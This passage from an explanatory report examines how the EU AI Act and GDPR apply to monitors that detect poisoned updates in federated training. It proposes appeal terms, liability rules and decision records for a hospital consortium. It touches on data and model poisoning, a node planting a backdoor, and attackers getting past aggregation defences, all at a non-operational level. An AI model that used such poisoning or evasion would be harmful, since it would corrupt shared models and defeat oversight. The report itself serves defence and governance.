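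Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists data and model poisoning among the attacks that providers should guard against, and the article itself provides for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". However, the article uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components, not for sending altered updates. It also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", whereas a consortium member that attacks its partners was authorised to take part. A court could well interpret the article to include malicious updates, since a narrow reading would leave an obvious gap. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

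Even on a broad reading, the Act regulates the AI system and contains no explicit duty to detect malicious nodes. A provider might comply by using robust aggregation and testing the finished model thoroughly, without scoring any nodes. An overly strict monitor could cause a breach. Article 10 requires training data to be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for, and excluding the only hospital that treats a rare disease makes the data less representative.

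The Act is unlikely to classify most monitors as high-risk systems in their own right. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. A monitor with a trained neural network, such as FedNIA, probably meets this definition, but a fixed rule such as a median-based cut-off may not. A monitor might count as high-risk as a safety component of a medical device. The Omnibus limits that category to components intended by their provider to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excludes those that only optimise performance. A supplier that advertises its monitor as protection for patients therefore faces a greater legal risk than one that promises better accuracy.

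The supplier may have duties even if the monitor isn't high-risk. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of tools used in it, so that the provider gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. Many of the monitors described so far come from academic research, so a coordinator that downloads one may have nobody to ask for help.

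### When a score is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable individual. If a phone belongs to one person and the coordinator links the phone's scores to an account, the scores are personal data. The person can ask to see them, and the coordinator needs a legal basis for keeping them. If the coordinator keeps no identifier, as in the phone systems Avent and colleagues describe, a stored score probably stops being personal data once nobody can connect it to the phone's owner.

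A hospital is an organisation, so its score is normally not personal data. One exception is a practice with a single doctor, because its score may reveal something about her work.

The hospital's update needs a separate assessment because, unlike the score, it may contain traces of patients' data. The Spanish data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor (AEPD and EDPS, 2025) warn developers not to assume that updates are anonymous. Their test is whether anyone could extract information about a person whose data was used in training. They expect extraction to be difficult in most cases, but want the organisation responsible for the data to check each system at the outset. This check matters more when the monitor stores past updates, as FLDetector does.

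### Does Article 22 cover an exclusion?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The decision must concern the person, rest solely on automated processing, and have a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Applied to nodes, these conditions give different answers:

| Node | Is the score personal data? | Is the effect significant? | Does Article 22 apply? |
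|---|---|---|---|
| Phone that helps to train a keyboard | Yes, if linked to an account | Hardly, since the keyboard still works | Probably not |
| Home computer that earns money | Usually | Possibly, if the owner loses a large deposit or regular income | Possibly |
| Practice with a single doctor | Possibly | Possibly, if she loses income or her good name | Possibly |
| Hospital | Normally not | The hospital may suffer, but it isn't a person | No |

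The patients of an excluded hospital can't rely on Article 22 either, because the decision concerns the hospital, not them. Taik and colleagues criticise research that treats a "client" as an abstract unit and ignores the people behind it. They point out that in a group of hospitals, the model also affects patients, doctors and administrators. The law has the same gap, since the people who lose most from the exclusion have no right to challenge it.

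The owner of a home computer may have a better case. The network could argue that it needs automated exclusion to carry out its contract with her, which is an exception Article 22 allows. But it must then let her give her point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The GDPR may therefore require an appeal procedure for a paid node that belongs to an individual, even if the network's own rules provide none.

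Article 22 can still apply when two companies divide the work. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose monitor sends scores to a coordinator might be making the decision if the coordinator nearly always follows them.

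Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid the rules on solely automated decisions either. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, interprets "solely" automated as "without meaningful human intervention". EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, describes how such intervention can fail in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could overrule the software, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers forbade them to overrule it. A reviewer with 240 alarms a day and a manager who dislikes delays would be in a similar position.

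The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its decision, the authority to disagree and the intention to protect those affected. In the hospital 14 case, the reviewer had enough information only because the hospital agreed to repeat its training and send a picture of a test object. An agreement obliging members to cooperate like this would improve her oversight more than another dashboard would.

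### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance on shared training supports monitoring but gives little detail. AEPD and EDPS say that looking for statistical outliers among the updates can usually mitigate data poisoning. They also consider finding and removing poisoned models more promising than robust aggregation. The tests on non-IID data give less reason for confidence in outlier detection.

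Advice from the AEPD and EDPS shows how hard it is to check data quality in practice. They suggest asking nodes for statistics about their data, testing whether an update improves the model, or measuring how far training moves a node's model. They note that the last measure is ambiguous. Some researchers take a large movement as a sign of good data when the data are IID, while others find that the opposite may hold when the data are not IID.

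The two agencies also want developers to keep the model free of bias. Removing outliers, such as the hospital with the rare-disease patients, can conflict with that goal. The paper's passage on poisoning includes no safeguard for honest nodes with unusual data. The paper is informational and does not represent an EDPS policy position, so a coordinator can't defend a wrongful exclusion just by citing it.

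NIST's 2025 taxonomy, also voluntary guidance, gives a more sceptical assessment. It describes aggregation rules meant to identify and exclude malicious updates, but says determined attackers can get past them. It also says that limiting the length of updates and adding noise help to some extent but usually reduce accuracy. Neither document sets an acceptable false positive or false negative rate.

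Technical standards are supposed to clarify how much protection against poisoning is "appropriate" under the AI Act, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. For now, providers largely have to work out the appropriate level themselves.

Guidance on human oversight is more useful for setting up a review. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) recommends formal, fail-safe oversight where an automated decision carries high risks for people, and allows lighter methods where the risks are low. The organisation should always define and document the oversight clearly. In shared training, a log entry might be enough for one ignored update, while banning a node would need written reasons and a named reviewer. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful for companies too. Levitina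 (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that the two laws do not adequately address the quality of oversight or the overseers' place in an organisation.

### What a consortium can agree in advance

Since an excluded hospital gets little help from the AI Act or the GDPR, its agreement with the other members matters most. An agreement for the 20 hospitals might contain these terms:

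| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | The coordinator may ignore a node's updates for three days. After that, a named person must confirm the exclusion. |
| Evidence | The hospital receives its scores, the threshold and the reasons within one working day. |
| Cooperation | The hospital must report new equipment and repeat a training run on request. |
| Appeal | The hospital has 14 days to appeal, and a panel decides within another ten. |
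| Payment | The hospital's share goes into a separate account until the appeal is over. |
| Liability | A member pays for harm it causes deliberately. For careless security, it pays up to a fixed limit. |
| Changes to the rules | A new threshold takes effect only after 30 days' notice. |

The liability term distinguishes between a hospital that carries out an attack and one whose careless security lets an intruder in, because investigators often can't tell at first which of them altered an update. If every hospital faced unlimited liability for what intruders did, few would join.

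The members of the panel shouldn't all work for the coordinator. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations from an AI system than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A panel with representatives of two member hospitals and an outside expert would reduce this problem, although the hospitals may still compete with one another.

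The panel also needs the power to change the result. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The length of an appeal also matters because the node misses rounds while it waits. Over the full 24 days, a hospital would miss 24 rounds if there is one round a day, and a node in a system with hourly rounds would miss 576. Winning the appeal can't fully make up for this. Each update is calculated from a particular version of the model, so adding the missed updates weeks later might move the model in the wrong direction. The coordinator could instead run extra rounds with the hospital or return to a saved version of the model, and it can pay the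 money it withheld.

Appeals also give evidence of how often the monitor is wrong. If a consortium bans 50 nodes over several years, and operators appeal ten of the bans and win six, at least 12 per cent of the bans were wrong, assuming the panel judged correctly. The true share may be higher, because not every operator appeals a wrongful ban.

Giving reasons also gives attackers useful feedback. In a network of 20 known hospitals, the coordinator can reduce this risk by disclosing the details only to the affected hospital and the panel, under a duty of confidentiality. In an open network, it can't enforce that duty against someone whose name it doesn't know.

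### Networks without a contract

In an open network, the published rules and the software that applies them largely replace a negotiated agreement. A court might treat joining under those rules and paying a deposit as a contract, but the other party would still have to find out who owns the node and where that owner is.

In AuditFL, a research prototype by Balla and Lalis, the coordinator can't change the deadlines, deposits or scoring policy after announcing a training task. Participants get their deposit back if they submit a usable file, so the hospital with the rare disease would lose its payment under a bad scoring rule, but not its deposit.

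None of AuditFL's six transaction types lets a node contest its score, although Balla and Lalis acknowledge that a coordinator may leave out available updates or use a weak scoring rule. A node can also lose its deposit if the coordinator can't retrieve the node's file, even if the storage service was at fault. This should be rare because the design assumes reliable storage, but a person could easily correct the mistake if nodes could appeal.

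The arrangements compare as follows:

| | Consortium with an agreement | Open network |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the node | Known | Often unknown |
| Who decides on exclusion | Coordinator, then a person | Software or validators |
| What an excluded node can do | Appeal, then go to court | Leave, or register again |
| What an attacker can lose | Whatever the agreement and the courts allow | Its deposit and future income |

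EigenAI's committee can settle only disputes over whether an answer is correct. An appeals panel should receive the same fee whatever it decides, to avoid that committee's conflict of interest.

Deposits are also a poor source of compensation. If a node with a $200 deposit plants a backdoor that causes $1 million in losses, the deposit covers 0.02 per cent of the losses. The victims would have to claim the rest from whoever sold or used the model, and if volunteers released it free of charge, the Product Liability Directive may not apply.

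The AI Act's security rules for general-purpose models don't close this gap. Article 55, which Nolte and colleagues also examine, requires adequate cybersecurity only for models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to begin at 10²⁵ computing operations in training. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and by six. For Covenant-72B this gives

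6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

or about a twentieth of that level. The largest open training run of its kind would therefore probably fall outside Article 55.

### The decision record

Whatever the legal route, the parties need evidence of what happened. A response to poisoning depends on who acted, what changed, when it changed, and whether others can verify the evidence, according to *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed. The survey finds these questions much harder to answer in federated learning than in central training, because the coordinator can't see the data and may itself be dishonest.

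For hospital 14, a usable record would look like this:

| Entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Node and round | Hospital 14, day 41 | Identifies the decision |
| Rule's version | Version 3, in force since day 1 | Shows whether the coordinator changed the rule after seeing the scores |
| Score | 9 | Lets the panel repeat the calculation |
| Threshold | 3.5 | Shows how clear the case was |
| Evidence | Scores of 2.8 and 3.2 on the two days before; new X-ray machine; score of 1.1 without its images | Separates a fault from an attack |
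| Action | Update ignored, then probation and readmission | Shows what the hospital lost |
| Reviewer | The consortium's data scientist, with her reasons | Shows who decided and whether a person really considered the case |
| Outcome of appeal | No appeal | Corrects the record if the monitor was wrong |

The coordinator should send the hospital a signed copy of the record at once, because a coordinator that holds the only copy can alter an entry after a dispute begins. A public log or a cryptographic proof gives stronger protection but costs more.

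Records of flagged nodes alone are of little use after a missed attack because they leave out the attacker, so the coordinator should keep every node's score from every round. Twenty hospitals running one round a day produce only 7,300 scores a year, which take almost no space. Storing the updates as well would take about 48 gigabytes a year for McMahan and colleagues' small image model. That is manageable, but an intruder might extract patients' data from the stored updates.

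For appeals, the coordinator can avoid most of this risk by keeping only a fingerprint of each update, while the hospital keeps the update. A hospital that appeals can then produce the file, and the panel can check that it matches the fingerprint. This doesn't work for investigating an attack that the monitor missed, because the attacker has a strong incentive to delete the file. A consortium that wants to trace attackers afterwards has to store the updates somewhere else and delete them after a fixed period. It could, for example, encrypt them with a key that the coordinator and an outside party can use only together.
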